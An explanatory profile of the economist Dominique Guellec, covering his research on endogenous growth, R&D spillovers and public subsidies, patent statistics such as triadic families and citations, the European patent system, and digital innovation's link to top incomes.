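# Dominique Guellec: career and work of a French innovation economist

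## How did Guellec come to study innovation, and what did his research on growth find?

Dominique Guellec is a French economist and statistician of innovation. For more than thirty years he has worked on two linked problems: how to measure new technology, and what governments can do to get more of it. His main posts:

- Before 1995: INSEE, the French statistical office
- From 1995: the OECD in Paris, where by 2003 he ran the science and technology indicators unit
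- 2004–05: chief economist of the European Patent Office in Munich
- By 2016: head of the OECD's Science and Technology Policy (STP) Division
- Since 2019: scientific adviser at the Observatoire des sciences et techniques (OST), the French body that measures science and technology

INSEE is the institute that produces France's official statistics and economic studies. Guellec graduated from ENSAE, a Paris school that trains statisticians and economists. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and the OECD (2026) describes its Economics Department's work as analysis, international benchmarking and policy advice. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (Bruegel's *Dominique Guellec*), the United Nations intellectual property agency WIPO and the French review La Vie des idées (La Vie des idées' *Dominique Guellec*) have short biographies of Guellec, but none lists the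 posts he held at INSEE or their dates.

Guellec's early publications suggest that he came to innovation through a question about trade. In the first one listed by EconBiz, a German catalogue of economics writing, he asked whether France could grow faster without widening its trade deficit. It dates from 1989, and its subtitle included the phrase "beyond price competitiveness". The question leads naturally to innovation because a country that sells better or newer products has less need to hold down its costs than one that competes on price. In 1993 he published an article on product innovation in the car industry and edited INSEE's *Innovation et compétitivité* (1993), a double issue of its methods series. A French Sénat bibliography lists one of its chapters, by P. Joly, on the facts and causes of the productivity slowdown. The same year, in *Innovation, propriété industrielle, croissance*,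 Ralle and Guellec (1993) linked growth to industrial property, the branch of law that includes patents. A patent gives an inventor the right, for a limited time, to stop others from using an invention.

### Endogenous growth

By then Guellec was already writing about endogenous growth theory, which would frame the rest of his work. Guellec (1992) set out the theory's main mechanisms in *Croissance endogène*, published in the journal *Économie & prévision*. Three years later he and Pierre Ralle published a 122-page pocket book, *Les nouvelles théories de la croissance*.

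The older theory, which Robert Solow formulated in 1956, does not explain technical progress. Each extra machine per worker adds a little less output than the one before, so growth per head slows to a stop unless technology improves, and Solow's model treats technology as coming from outside the economy. In endogenous growth theory, technical progress results from economic choices such as research and development (R&D), meaning organised work to gain new knowledge and turn it into products or processes. Lordon's survey of the time, *Théorie de la croissance*, separates two ways of modelling this. In one, each firm's investment adds to a stock of knowledge on which all firms draw, which keeps the return on capital from falling. In the other, the economist models a research sector explicitly. A Université Paris 1 (2025) lecture on growth points out that if knowledge were a mere by-product of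 production, nobody would have reason to hold it back, whereas firms must decide to spend money on research if it is a separate activity.

Why that spending is a problem follows from the nature of ideas. Take a factory that makes 100 engines a day. Build a second one beside it, hire a second workforce, and output doubles. Nobody has to invent the engine again, because its design is non-rival: one person's use leaves it available to everyone else. With output Y, capital K, labour L, a stock of ideas A, and a fraction a between 0 and 1, a simple version is

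Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Doubling K and L doubles Y, and doubling A as well quadruples it. Output then rises more than in proportion to the inputs, which economists call increasing returns.

Under perfect competition, each unit of capital or labour is paid what the last unit adds to output. In this equation, capital therefore receives aY and labour (1−a)Y, which add up to Y, so nothing is left to pay the researchers who produce A. This result depends on constant returns to capital and labour, an assumption that critics dispute. Les Économistes atterrés, a group of French economists critical of mainstream theory, argue in *Les innovations techniques et la croissance endogène* (2025) that macroeconomists assume constant returns so that they can pay each factor its marginal product. They add that a smooth function fits real machines badly, because a machine built for one crew cannot be adapted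 to an arbitrary number of workers. This second objection matters more for a single plant than for a whole economy, where such irregularities partly average out. The first is harder to dismiss, and Guellec later had to assume constant returns in his own statistics.

If competition leaves nothing for research, a firm will pay for it only when it can charge more than the cost of one more copy. This extra income, above what a competitive market would pay, is called a market rent, and it can come from a patent or a dominant position, for example. Rents only partly solve the problem. The higher price keeps out some people who could have used the idea at no cost to anyone, and the inventor still collects only part of the benefit, because rivals learn from the product and customers often gain more than they pay. Spillovers are benefits from one party's R&D that reach others who did not pay for it.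 Where they are large, research benefits society more than the firm, and firms do too little of it.

Firms can also spend too much on research, because some of what a newcomer earns comes from the rent of the firm it displaces. Joseph Schumpeter called growth in which new products and firms displace old ones creative destruction. Theory alone can't establish whether this effect outweighs spillovers, so economists have to measure how large spillovers are.

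On balance, Guellec and Ralle favored public action. Hatzfeld (1995), in *New Theories of Growth*, a review of their book, quotes their summary: growth is "long term, doubtless; stable, in part; spontaneously optimal, no". By his account, they thought a state could finance or protect research, provide education and public capital, and perhaps coordinate private investors. In endogenous growth models, unlike others, policy can change the rate of growth as well as the level of output. A policy that adds 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth leaves output about 6% higher after thirty years, and the gap keeps widening. Hatzfeld also drew the bleaker conclusion that history and starting conditions matter a great deal, and that endogenous growth by itself would never let poor countries catch up with rich ones.

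In *Les politiques de soutien à l'innovation technologique*, Guellec (2001) reviewed patents, subsidies, public procurement, tax relief and public research. He judged that the standard case for public support, that research returns more to society than to the firm, was no longer enough. This gap in returns means that extra research would be worth having, but a subsidy may still pay firms for work they were going to do anyway. So there were two things to measure, the size of the gap and how firms respond to public money, and the OECD had the data for both.

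### R&D and productivity in 16 countries

Guellec did this work with Bruno van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie, an economist at the Université libre de Bruxelles. They reported a first set of estimates in *R&D and Productivity Growth* (2001), published in *OECD Economic Studies*. They took the analysis further in *From R&D to Productivity Growth* (2004), an article in the *Oxford Bulletin of Economics and Statistics* on whether it matters who does the research and who pays for it.

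The data cover 16 OECD countries from 1980 to 1998, including the United States, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Canada and smaller economies such as Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden. The two economists wanted to explain multifactor productivity (MFP), which is output divided by a weighted sum of labour and capital, or roughly how much an economy produces from given inputs.

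In the working-paper version of November 2003, Guellec and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie describe how they built three stocks of R&D capital for each country, by adding up past spending and writing off 15% a year. One is business R&D. Another is public R&D, done in universities and government laboratories. The foreign stock is the business R&D of the other 15 countries, and each of these counts for more the closer its spread of patents across 50 technology classes lies to the home country's. The long-run relation, slightly simplified, is

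log MFP = b₁ log(business) + b₂ log(foreign) + b₃ log(public) + country effect + year effect + controls

The controls are for the business cycle and German reunification. Each b is an elasticity, the percentage change in productivity that goes with a 1% change in the stock. To separate lasting effects from short-run movements, they estimated the relation with an error correction model, in which productivity closes a fraction of the gap to its long-run level each year. They estimated this fraction at 0.205. The long-run elasticity is the yearly coefficient on a stock divided by this fraction; for business R&D, it is 0.027 / 0.205 = 0.13.

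| R&D stock | Yearly coefficient | Long-run elasticity | Productivity gain from a 10% larger stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.027 | 0.13 | about 1.3% |
| Public | 0.035 | 0.17 | about 1.7% |
| Foreign | 0.094 | 0.46 | about 4.6% |

The last column shows one-off gains in the level of productivity. The abstract of the 2001 article gives them as per cent "in productivity growth", which a reader could easily take for the permanently faster growth predicted by endogenous growth theory, but the equation does not show that. The R&D stock is also different from the R&D budget. If a country with flat R&D spending raised it by 10% and kept it there, the stock would be only about 8% larger after ten years.

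The three elasticities are also not quite comparable. Statisticians already count a firm's researchers and laboratories in the labour and capital used to calculate MFP, so the 0.13 captures only what business R&D yields beyond an ordinary return, much of it spillovers to other firms. The estimates for public and foreign research include nearly the whole effect. Even so, 0.13 is large compared with the roughly 2% of business output that firms spent on R&D, and the authors concluded that society's return was well above the normal private one, as the theory required.

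They admitted that the foreign figure looks surprisingly high, since a well-known earlier estimate by David Coe and Elhanan Helpman was 0.29. They attributed the high figure to any one country being small beside the rest of the OECD, and to absorbing a technology costing less than inventing it. But when they ran the regression on yearly growth rates instead of levels, the foreign elasticity dropped to 0.05 and the public one was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They took this as a sign that public research takes time to work, which is plausible. The main results held when they dropped any single country. Still, the direction of the foreign effect is more certain than its size.

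Countries whose firms do a lot of R&D gain more from foreign and public research, presumably because their researchers can understand what others have found. This absorptive capacity makes the prediction about catching up less gloomy, since a follower can gain a great deal from abroad if it also does its own research. Ireland had the fastest MFP growth in the sample, at 3.4% a year, while its business R&D stock grew by almost 11%. Small countries also seemed to benefit more from foreign R&D than large ones, but that difference disappeared after controlling for R&D intensity.

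Public research had a larger effect where universities did more of it and government laboratories less. Its effect was smaller where defence took a bigger share or where business funded more of the universities' work. The authors guess that business contracts pull universities away from basic research, where they do the most good. Over the period, the elasticity of business R&D rose by about 0.005 a year, while that of public R&D fell. They suggest the fall may have happened because public laboratories were slow to move into information technology.

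These findings have several limits. The MFP index assumes constant returns and perfect competition, which the theory of non-rival ideas rules out. Guellec and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie acknowledged this and used instrumental variables to limit the resulting bias. They left education out of the model. Causation can also run the other way, as Guellec pointed out at a public debate in Paris in 2013, recorded in Société Française de Statistique's *Innovation et recherche-développement* (2013). He said that firms that want to innovate, such as carmakers, do R&D for that reason, so a country's R&D intensity is partly a result of its industries. Averages over 16 countries and two decades are also a poor guide to any one country, and Guellec and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie warned that "little can be said about country specificities".

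### Does public money displace business R&D?

When a government pays for research in firms, it may only replace money the firms would have spent themselves. It may also raise the wages of a limited supply of researchers, so that other firms do less research. Guellec and van Pottelsberghe tested for these effects in an OECD paper, *The impact of public R&D expenditure on business R&D*, and published a journal version in *Economics of Innovation and New Technology* (Guellec and Van Pottelsberghe De La Potterie, 2003). They used data for 17 OECD countries over about two decades and related the R&D that business paid for itself to four policy tools: grants, procurement contracts, tax incentives, and research in public laboratories and universities. National totals include the effects on subsidised firms' competitors, which a study of the subsidised firms alone would miss.

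On average, each dollar of direct funding was associated with 1.70 dollars of research, including 70 cents from the firms. Tax incentives also raised business spending on research, though only briefly. Both worked better when governments kept them stable, since firms invest less if they doubt the support will continue. The two were also substitutes, so greater use of one made the other less effective. This matters for policy because finance ministries tend to run tax breaks and research ministries grants, and neither has much reason to track what the other does.

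ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank in Washington, still quoted the 1.70 figure to argue that federal R&D draws in private money instead of crowding it out. But the figure is an average across countries, and it measures dollars spent. If some of the extra 70 cents went into higher pay for the same researchers, the increase in research was smaller. Governments may also spend more in good years, or on industries that were about to expand anyway, which is hard to distinguish from a true effect of the subsidy in country panel data.

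In *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (2019), Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen dealt with that problem more directly. They isolated the effect of public money by using predicted changes in defence R&D, which have less to do with the prospects of any particular industry. In data on industries across the OECD and on individual French firms, they too found crowding in. Their better evidence supports the direction of the earlier result, but it is in tension with Guellec and van Pottelsberghe's description of defence as capturing resources that could have gone to more productive uses. The two views are partly compatible, since military money might well increase the amount of business R&D while reducing how much each euro of it raises productivity.

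### French innovation policy in 2013

At the Paris debate on 10 September 2013, Guellec applied this way of thinking to France. The Société Française de Statistique reconstructed the discussion from notes, so the record reflects the sense of his remarks more than their wording. He doubted the common belief that France is good at science but mediocre at innovation, since it ranked behind Germany, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries on publications. He also thought the state kept adding schemes without evaluating or closing the old ones, until none was big enough to matter. Despite all the measures to bring public research and companies together, the value of contracts that public research bodies billed to private firms had risen only from 700 million euros in 2000 to 750 million in 2010.

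The largest scheme was the research tax credit, which lets firms deduct part of their R&D spending from their tax bill. France introduced it in 1983, made it permanent in 2004 and greatly enlarged it in 2008. By 2013 it cost 3 to 5 billion euros a year, equal to about a fifth of all business R&D. Guellec said that it worked, since a firm hesitating over a project might go ahead once the price fell. But he argued that R&D is useful only with other things around it, and he compared subsidising it alone to slashing the price of only pasta in a supermarket, which would be expensive and might not change how anyone eats. He also objected that the credit was unselective. Together with other aid, it let a young technology company last seven or eight years without selling anything, and such companies held on to skilled people whom growing firms needed. The aid therefore supported new firms but blocked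 the closure of unsuccessful ones, which is also part of Schumpeter's creative destruction.

When a participant asked for studies of the credit's effectiveness, Guellec is recorded as answering that it was effective and that many countries had one. No French evaluation appears in the record. In his own panel results, the effect of tax incentives was short-lived, which would have justified a more guarded reply.

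Guellec was less enthusiastic about the competitiveness clusters (*pôles de compétitivité*), in which the state supports joint projects between companies and laboratories in a region. An evaluation in 2012 had found worthwhile activity among the members but few new companies. He said that local clusters helped to raise money from regions and cities, but that excellence does not follow geography and that large firms with sites all over France were split between several clusters.

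One participant disagreed firmly. He cited Alfred Marshall, the economist who had explained why firms in one trade gain from being near each other, and the industrial districts of northern Italy, where small firms such as the chair makers of Friuli had built strong industries by pooling knowledge and equipment. He argued that history, sociology and politics had mattered as much as technology. Guellec replied that he did not doubt the gains from proximity, only the state's ability to produce them on purpose. He said that many studies had found the effect of clustering to be modest, that a recent report on Norway's clusters was rather negative, and that Silicon Valley companies cooperated with partners all over the world. The record gives no reply to the participant's other point, that the French clusters were not strictly local. The aviation cluster, for example, was spread across Toulouse,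 Bordeaux and Paris, so it can hardly show how much firms gain from proximity.

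## What did he contribute to patent statistics and to the European Patent Office?

The OECD hired Guellec in 1995 to run a project on new indicators of research and innovation, especially indicators of outputs, meaning what research produces. Governments already had fairly good figures for inputs such as spending. At the 2013 debate recorded by the Société Française de Statistique, Guellec recalled that the OECD had sought output indicators in 1964 and 1981, and that they were again near the top of its programme in 2010.

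Counting innovations requires deciding what is new and useful. Innovation surveys leave much of that to companies, which must judge whether this year's phone or car is "significantly improved". Guellec suspected that this vagueness explained some odd results, such as Portuguese firms appearing more innovative than Finnish ones. Patents seemed more reliable because an examiner applies written criteria of novelty and industrial usefulness, the applicant has to pay, and anyone can download the records.

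### Why raw patent counts mislead

Guellec used the example of a bicycle wheel to explain the main difficulty with patent counts. By his figures, Japan granted 400,000 patents a year and France 12,000, but a Japanese applicant would patent each spoke of the wheel, while a French one would patent the wheel as a whole. Narrow patents can't explain the whole gap, though, because Japan also has about twice as many people as France and a large electronics industry, and electronics firms patent heavily.

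Geography also distorts the counts, because companies tend to file at home and in nearby markets. *The Worldwide Count of Priority Patents*, which Guellec wrote with de Rassenfosse, Dernis and others (2012), points out that US patent office figures overstate the inventiveness of Canada and Mexico as well as the United States.

In 2009 the OECD published advice on these problems in its *Patent Statistics Manual*, which replaced a first edition of 1994. Pluvia Zuniga and Guellec drafted it with contributions from four colleagues, though the acknowledgements don't identify who wrote which chapter (OECD 2009). Zuniga and Guellec warn against comparing patent counts from different national offices. To measure inventiveness, they recommend dating each patent by its first filing anywhere in the world, because that date is closest to the invention. The choice of date can change how countries rank.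 Among European patents for 2000, Germany leads by date of first filing and the United States by date of grant.

They also recommend crediting a patent to the country where the inventor lives, even if the owner is elsewhere. In 2001, Guellec and van Pottelsberghe had used differences between the inventor's and owner's countries to track research across borders. The chapter *Indicators of the Internationalisation of Science and Technology* (2009) draws on their work for two measures: patents that foreigners own on domestic inventions, and patents that residents own on inventions made abroad. The two economists estimated that foreign companies applied for more than 30% of the patents on inventions made in Belgium.

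### Triadic families

A patent family is the set of patents that protect one invention in different countries. Grupp and colleagues had written about triadic families in 1996, but the OECD took its definition from *Using patent counts for cross-country comparisons of technology output* (Dernis, Guellec and van Pottelsberghe, 2001). A triadic patent family consists of an application at the European Patent Office (EPO), another at the Japan Patent Office and a granted patent in the United States, with at least one first filing in common. The definition requires a US grant because the US office did not publish applications until 2001.

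Filing in all three places is expensive, so companies do it only for inventions from which they expect a good return. Suppose that inventors in country A make 100 inventions and file three narrow applications for each, while inventors in country B make 150 and file one for each. A's companies take 20 of their inventions to all three offices, merging the narrow applications for each one, and B's companies take 45. A leads by 300 to 150 in applications, but B leads by 45 to 20 in inventions filed at all three offices.

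The Manual gives countries' shares of triadic families and of applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), which lets a company file one international application and choose countries later. For inventions first filed in 2000, Britain and France swap places between the two measures.

| Country | PCT applications | Triadic families | Most-cited tenth of PCT applications |
|---|---|---|---|
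| United Kingdom | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| France | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Germany | 13% | 13% | 17% |
| Japan | 10% | 31% | 17% |
| United States | 40% | 33% | 31% |

These figures are rounded, so Britain's lead in the first column may be tiny, but France is ahead on both measures that favour valuable patents. Japan's share is harder to interpret because it ranges from 10% to 31%. Japanese companies took up the PCT late, which lowers the first and last figures, and the true share could be almost anywhere in that range.

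Zuniga and Guellec wrote that triadic families eliminate the home advantage. This slightly overstates the case, because a Korean company has to file in three foreign systems and a Japanese one in only two. Three years later, de Rassenfosse and colleagues wrote only that the advantage was smaller. They also noted that triadic data arrive about 40 months late and leave out inventions of local interest, which matter for small firms and developing countries.

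They instead counted first filings worldwide, using data from 52 patent offices that received 98.5% of them in 2005. Where a record did not name the inventor's country, they looked for it in later filings for the same invention. This count is better for spotting new technologies early, but national rules again affect the totals. They acknowledge this and present the count as a measure of general inventiveness, with triadic families still the better guide to high-value inventions.

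### Citations

Another way to account for a patent's value is to count how often later patents cite it. A citation suggests that somebody is still spending money on the technology. It may also mean that an examiner used the earlier patent to limit what a later applicant could claim. Several studies have found that highly cited patents tend to be worth more.

Older patents have had more time to collect citations, so analysts usually count only those from the first five years after publication. They can also divide a patent's citations by the average for patents of the same age. By that measure, a 1990 patent with two citations against an average of one is more remarkable than a 1985 patent with four against an average of four.

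*Utilisation et analyse des citations de brevets* (2009), the Manual's chapter on citations, explains that citation practices also differ between patent offices. American patents filed between 1991 and 2001 cited about eleven earlier patents each, and European ones about four. US applicants must disclose all relevant earlier work they know of, and risk penalties if they don't. At the EPO, examiners add about 95% of the citations and try to keep the list short.

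Guellec acknowledged to the Paris audience that half of all patents are never cited and that, by some estimates, 1% of patents hold 99% of the value, although he thought the other patents might still play a part. A participant objected that people can trade citations as favours, a practice mathematicians had complained about in their own field. Guellec agreed that citations were a noisy indicator. Favour-trading is less of a concern for European patents, because examiners do most of the citing.

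His use of citations to judge China is easier to question. In 2013 he doubted the quality of Chinese research partly because other patents rarely cited Chinese ones. But according to the Manual, 90% of the patents that EPO examiners cited were European, German, British, American or international documents, and examiners in Japan and the United States mostly cited patents from their own countries. Examiners at these offices would have been unlikely to cite a good invention patented only in China.

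He also warned of the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest. He said that the technologies in the iPhone already existed and that the innovation lay in design and ease of use, which patent counts largely miss.

### At the European Patent Office

The EPO grew out of a convention that European countries signed in Munich in 1973. An applicant files once, in English, French or German, and a single examination can lead to protection in many countries. According to the author biographies on The Portobello Bookshop's page *Bruno van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie*, Guellec's job as the EPO's chief economist was to inform its policy on economic questions and study patenting in Europe. He stayed until December 2005, then returned to the OECD, and van Pottelsberghe succeeded him.

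The biographies do not credit him with any particular decision of the office. The best evidence of what he worked on there is a group of studies about why patent applications were getting longer. The studies were published from 2006 onwards, but the researchers had presented the work at a conference in Copenhagen in March 2005, while Guellec was in the post.

In the first, *When small is beautiful*, van Pottelsberghe, Archontopoulos and colleagues (2006) mainly measured the size of patent applications. Using a database of 2 million EPO applications, they found that the average size had doubled in twenty years. In *Claiming more*, van Zeebroeck, van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie and Guellec (2007) then looked for causes of this growth in the 1,551,769 applications filed from 1982 to 2004. They measured size in pages and in claims, the numbered statements that define what an applicant wants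 to control.

The average application had 14 claims in 1994 and 21 in 2004, and average length rose from 20 pages in 1994 to 30 in 2002. The number of applications also doubled in about ten years, so examiners faced roughly three times as many claims. A few applications had far more claims than average, including one with 19,368 that Angiotech, a Swiss biotechnology company, filed internationally in 2004.

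More claims usually mean that an applicant wants broader protection, but a single claim to "rodents" covers more than three claims that each name one kind of rodent. Applicants may also add claims as fallbacks in case an examiner rejects the main one, to hide the real invention from competitors, or because they don't yet know which of hundreds of chemical compounds will work.

Van Zeebroeck and colleagues tested four explanations: the spread of national drafting habits, more complex research, the rise of new fields such as biotechnology and computing, and filing strategies. They found evidence for all four, but less for filing strategies. Applications from common-law countries such as the United States, where much of the law comes from judges' decisions, were much longer than those from continental Europe. Earlier research had found the same difference in commercial contracts, and some legal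 scholars attribute it to American lawyers' distrust of judges and to European legal codes that already supply standard terms.

The PCT then spread the American style, because a company that plans to file in many countries finds it easier to write one document that will satisfy the US office and send it everywhere. This explanation is convincing, but companies also tend to choose the international route for inventions they hope to sell abroad. Some of the extra length may therefore come from the inventions rather than the drafting style, and this is hard to rule out with this kind of data.

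The result matters for patent statistics because economists had often used the number of claims to measure a patent's breadth or value. In *Research Policy*, van Zeebroeck and colleagues (2009) challenged that practice, since part of the growth in claims came from changes in the patent system. Differences in the number of claims between American and German patents may mostly reflect how lawyers draft them.

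### The 2007 book

In 2007 Guellec and van Pottelsberghe published a book about the patent system, in which both had worked. They wrote that patent offices had faced an "avalanche" of applications for more than ten years, and that this cast doubt on whether patents could still encourage innovation and spread technology (Van Pottelsberghe and Guellec, 2007). They attributed the increase to new technologies, more aggressive company strategies and the gradual harmonisation of patent systems around the world.

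In *The Economics of the European Patent System*, Guellec and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie treat a patent as a compromise between the inventor and the people who could use the invention. Suppose, for example, that 100 workshops could use a new method that costs nothing to copy, and that the amounts they value it at are spread evenly from zero to 100 euros. If all of them use it, the total benefit is 5,000 euros. A patent owner earns the most by charging 50 euros. Half the workshops then pay, which brings in 2,500 euros, and the other half go without, so 1,250 euros of benefit is lost.

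If the method cost 2,000 euros to develop and nobody would have developed it without a patent, society still has a net gain of 1,750 euros. But if somebody would have developed it anyway, the patent causes only the loss. Examiners try to separate these cases by refusing patents on anything old or obvious. They are less reliable with three times as many claims to check, and competitors meanwhile have to guess which claims will survive.

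Fees can help by discouraging speculative applications, and renewal fees that rise each year lead owners to give up patents that earn little, so that anyone can use the invention. But small companies find the fees hardest to pay, so some countries give them discounts. Europe also has only partial control over what applicants write. *Patent inflation in Europe* (Van Zeebroeck, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2008) found that changes in American fees significantly affected the size of applications. If companies write their applications for the US patent office first, a European fee on extra claims will have less effect than it would if they applied only in Europe.

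Europe's patent system is also fragmented. The EPO examines an application once but traditionally grants a bundle of national patents. The owner must validate each one and pay to keep it in force, and may have to sue in several countries, whose courts can disagree. According to de Rassenfosse and colleagues, the European route is worth the cost for an applicant who wants protection in more than three countries.

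The unitary patent, available since 1 June 2023, removes part of this burden. After the EPO grants a patent, the owner can request a single title covering all the participating EU countries, of which there were 17 at the start. The owner pays one renewal fee, and the new Unified Patent Court can rule on infringement or validity for all of these countries at once, so an owner can lose the patent in all of them in one case. Spain stayed out, and the United Kingdom and Switzerland cannot take part because they are not in the EU. Owners can still choose the old bundle of national patents, which may be cheaper for two or three countries. The examination is unchanged, so the unitary patent does not address weak patents or overlong applications.

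In a review for the journal *Innovation: Management, Policy & Practice*, He (2007) called *The Economics of the European Patent System* a "landmark integration" of economics and expert knowledge. He praised its history of patents, which starts with the Venetian law of 1474, and welcomed a book on Europe because research had focused overwhelmingly on the United States. The authors' inside knowledge is a strength, but they were judging an institution that had employed them both, and van Pottelsberghe was still its chief economist when the book came out.

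### Markets for patents

In 2010 Guellec, Thierry Madiès and Jean-Claude Prager wrote a report on patent markets for the Conseil d'analyse économique, a council of economists that advises the French prime minister. In principle, these markets let an inventor without a factory sell a patent to somebody who has one. A company can also buy a patent just to stop others from using it.

At the 2013 debate, Guellec said that Google had paid 12 billion dollars for Motorola mostly to get its patents. Yet patents are hard to price. One method is to look at recent sales of similar patents, but companies keep these deals secret because they could reveal their strategy.

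Guellec agreed with a participant who doubted that anyone could measure what patents do for a company's output, and he called such a measure the Holy Grail. A company that starts using a patented invention usually reorganises its work at the same time, as companies do when they bring in computers, and no one can observe the same company making all those changes without the patent. He said the only available comparison is with making no change at all.

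## What did he argue about digital innovation and AI as head of an OECD division?

After his time in Munich, Guellec moved from measuring innovation towards advising governments on it. He headed a division that studied individual countries when he and Vincent-Lancrin wrote the OECD's 2014 review of French innovation policy. Ken Guy headed the Science and Technology Policy (STP) Division in March 2014, according to a seminar announcement from the University of Sussex (Humma, 2014). Guellec had taken over that division by September 2016. Nolan, Galindo-Rueda and colleagues still thank him as its head in a report that drew on a November 2018 workshop. He probably left in 2019, when he became an adviser to the OST.

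According to Bruegel, the division dealt with science and innovation policy, biotechnology, nanotechnology and space, and studied national innovation systems. In a Paris talk on 5 April 2018, *Les politiques d'innovation face à la digitalisation*, Guellec (2018) said the OECD's job was to tell member countries what the others were doing, help them organise their data and pass on good practice.

The division also coordinated the *Science, Technology and Innovation Outlook*, a regular survey of trends and policies. The 2016 edition, OECD (2016), drew on more than 300 indicators and governments' answers to a questionnaire. According to the acknowledgements in OECD (2018), the next edition was a collective effort under Guellec's guidance. He co-wrote two of its 14 chapters, one with Caroline Paunov on innovation policy in the digital age and one with two other colleagues on public research funding.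 Other people wrote both chapters on AI, so what the *Outlook* says about AI is poor evidence of his own opinions. The division still coordinated the *Outlook* in 2025, long after he had left, and OECD (2025) lists its staff.

### From software to top incomes

Guellec set out his own view most fully in *Digital Innovation and the Distribution of Income*, which began as joint work with the OECD economist Paunov. Paunov and Guellec (2017) wrote a first version for a US National Bureau of Economic Research conference and noted that it did not necessarily represent the OECD's views. Guellec and Paunov (2017) then issued it as a working paper. Guellec (2021) published the final chapter under his name alone, noting that most of the research and ideas were already in the joint paper.

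They wanted to explain why the highest incomes had risen faster than the rest. In *Distributional National Accounts*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2016) found that the top 1% of US adults earned on average 27 times as much as the bottom 50% in 1980, and 81 times as much in 2014. Guellec's chapter repeats these numbers but wrongly compares the top 1% with the "bottom 1 percent", a mistake already in the first draft.

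The proposed explanation is that ideas have always been non-rival, but most used to need a physical carrier. Publishers had to print and ship each copy of a book, and carmakers had to build each car that used a new design, so every extra customer added to their costs. Software needs no such carrier, so an extra copy costs almost nothing. Average cost therefore keeps falling as sales grow, and the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost.

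Digital technology also makes it cheaper to launch something new. A programmer doesn't need a factory, can rent computing power and can sell worldwide over the internet. In an appendix, Guellec puts this into a simple model. A company spends R on research and F on production facilities and marketing, then d on each copy, and sells V copies at price p. It makes a profit only if

V > (R + F) / (p − d)

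When F and d fall, a product can pay for itself with fewer sales.

Suppose two companies make kettles and two make apps, and in each pair one product is slightly better. Each market has 1.2 million buyers. The better kettle maker's factory can produce only 650,000 kettles, so its rival sells the rest. The better app maker can supply everyone at once.

| | Kettle | App |
|---|---|---|
| Research (R) | €1 million | €1 million |
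| Production and marketing (F) | €4 million | €0.2 million |
| Cost per copy (d) | €20 | €0 |
| Price (p) | €30 | €10 |
| Sales needed to break even | 500,000 | 120,000 |
| Sales of the better product | 650,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Sales of its rival | 550,000 | 0 |
| Profit on the better product | €1.5 million | €10.8 million |
| Profit of its rival | €0.5 million | −€1.2 million |

Both products earn 10 euros a copy, and both leaders have only a small advantage in quality. But the app maker is in a winner-take-all market, where a slightly better product can capture most or all of the sales.

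Its position is also less secure. Each extra version of a product costs another F, so the kettle maker would need 400,000 extra sales to justify releasing a new model early, while an app maker would need only 20,000. New apps therefore appear more often, and any of them could take the whole market. Until that happens, the leader has little reason to cut its price, because a low price would not keep out a better product. This is why Guellec can expect both more concentrated markets and faster creative destruction.

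Market leaders try to protect their position. Many benefit from network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as others join. They can also withhold data from competitors, promote technical standards that make it harder to switch, or buy promising start-ups, as Facebook did with Instagram and WhatsApp.

The resulting market rents go mainly to people who are already well off. Investors receive what is left after the company has paid everyone else, and they demand a higher average return (a risk premium) because they could lose everything. Top managers gain because a slightly better or worse decision can now win or lose an entire market. Companies pay them partly in shares and options because their performance is hard to check. Most other employees get the going rate for their job, and companies can outsource work such as cleaning and security. Guellec sees one benefit for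 equality, which is that newcomers have a better chance of replacing the people at the top.

However, a risk premium is hard to tell apart from a rent. If ten companies each spend 1.2 million euros on an app and one of them wins all the sales, worth 12 million, the winner makes 10.8 million but the ten together only break even. Anyone who looked only at the winner would think the industry was extremely profitable. Guellec accepts that high returns may be no higher than investors need, which makes it hard to say how much of them a government could tax away without reducing innovation.

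### The evidence

Some of the evidence is that international patent applications and the income share of the top 1% both began to grow faster in the mid-1990s in 13 OECD countries, but many other things also began to grow faster then. The link is less clear when countries are compared. The top 1% gained much more in the United States, Britain and Australia than in Germany, Japan, Denmark and Switzerland, where companies also spend heavily on R&D.

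Company data fit the theory better. Among listed American companies outside finance, the return on invested capital of the most profitable firms rose from less than 30% in the early 1990s to 100% in 2014, while the median rose only slightly. Industries that used more information technology also became more concentrated after the mid-1990s, and the companies in them changed rank more often.

To test this more closely, Guellec used work by Bas, Paunov and Rodriguez-Montemayor on listed American companies from 1992 to 2013. They measured concentration by the share of an industry's sales made by its largest 5% of firms, and risk by how much share prices moved. Executives earned more after their industry had become more concentrated or riskier, and the increase came from performance-related pay, not from salaries. They found no such link for average wages.

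The results for profits are weaker than Guellec's text suggests. He writes that both concentration and volatility are associated with higher profits. In his table, the estimate for concentration is significant only at the 10% level, and the one for volatility can't be distinguished from zero. This matters because profits are supposed to link market structure to investors' incomes.

He also studied labour's share of income in 16 manufacturing industries across 27 OECD countries from 1995 to 2011, to see whether a rise in a country's patenting reduced that share more in industries that rely heavily on patents. Comparing industries within the same country and year removes the effect of anything that hits them all equally, such as a recession. The estimated difference in elasticity was −0.064. Guellec takes this to mean that if patenting doubled, labour's share would fall by 6.4% more in the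 most patent-intensive industry than in the least. But the equation uses logarithms, so the extra fall would be about 4.3% (2^(−0.064) ≈ 0.957), for example from 60% of income to 57.4%.

This is only an indirect test of the theory, because it counts all patents, digital or not, and covers only manufacturing, which excludes software companies and online platforms. Automation could also explain the result without rents, if the industries that patent most are also the ones replacing workers with machines.

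It is also unclear whether executive pay is tied more closely to the incomes of the top 1% than to everyone else's. Its average growth had a correlation of 0.70 with income growth among the top 1% and 0.60 with income growth among the middle 40%. With only about twenty years of data, that difference could easily be chance.

### Other explanations

Guellec presented digital innovation as one cause alongside globalisation, the growth of finance, machines that replace unskilled workers, and weaker trade unions. He added that digital technology had encouraged some of these other changes. This is plausible, but it makes the separate effect of digital technology harder to measure. He left the question of how much each cause mattered to later research.

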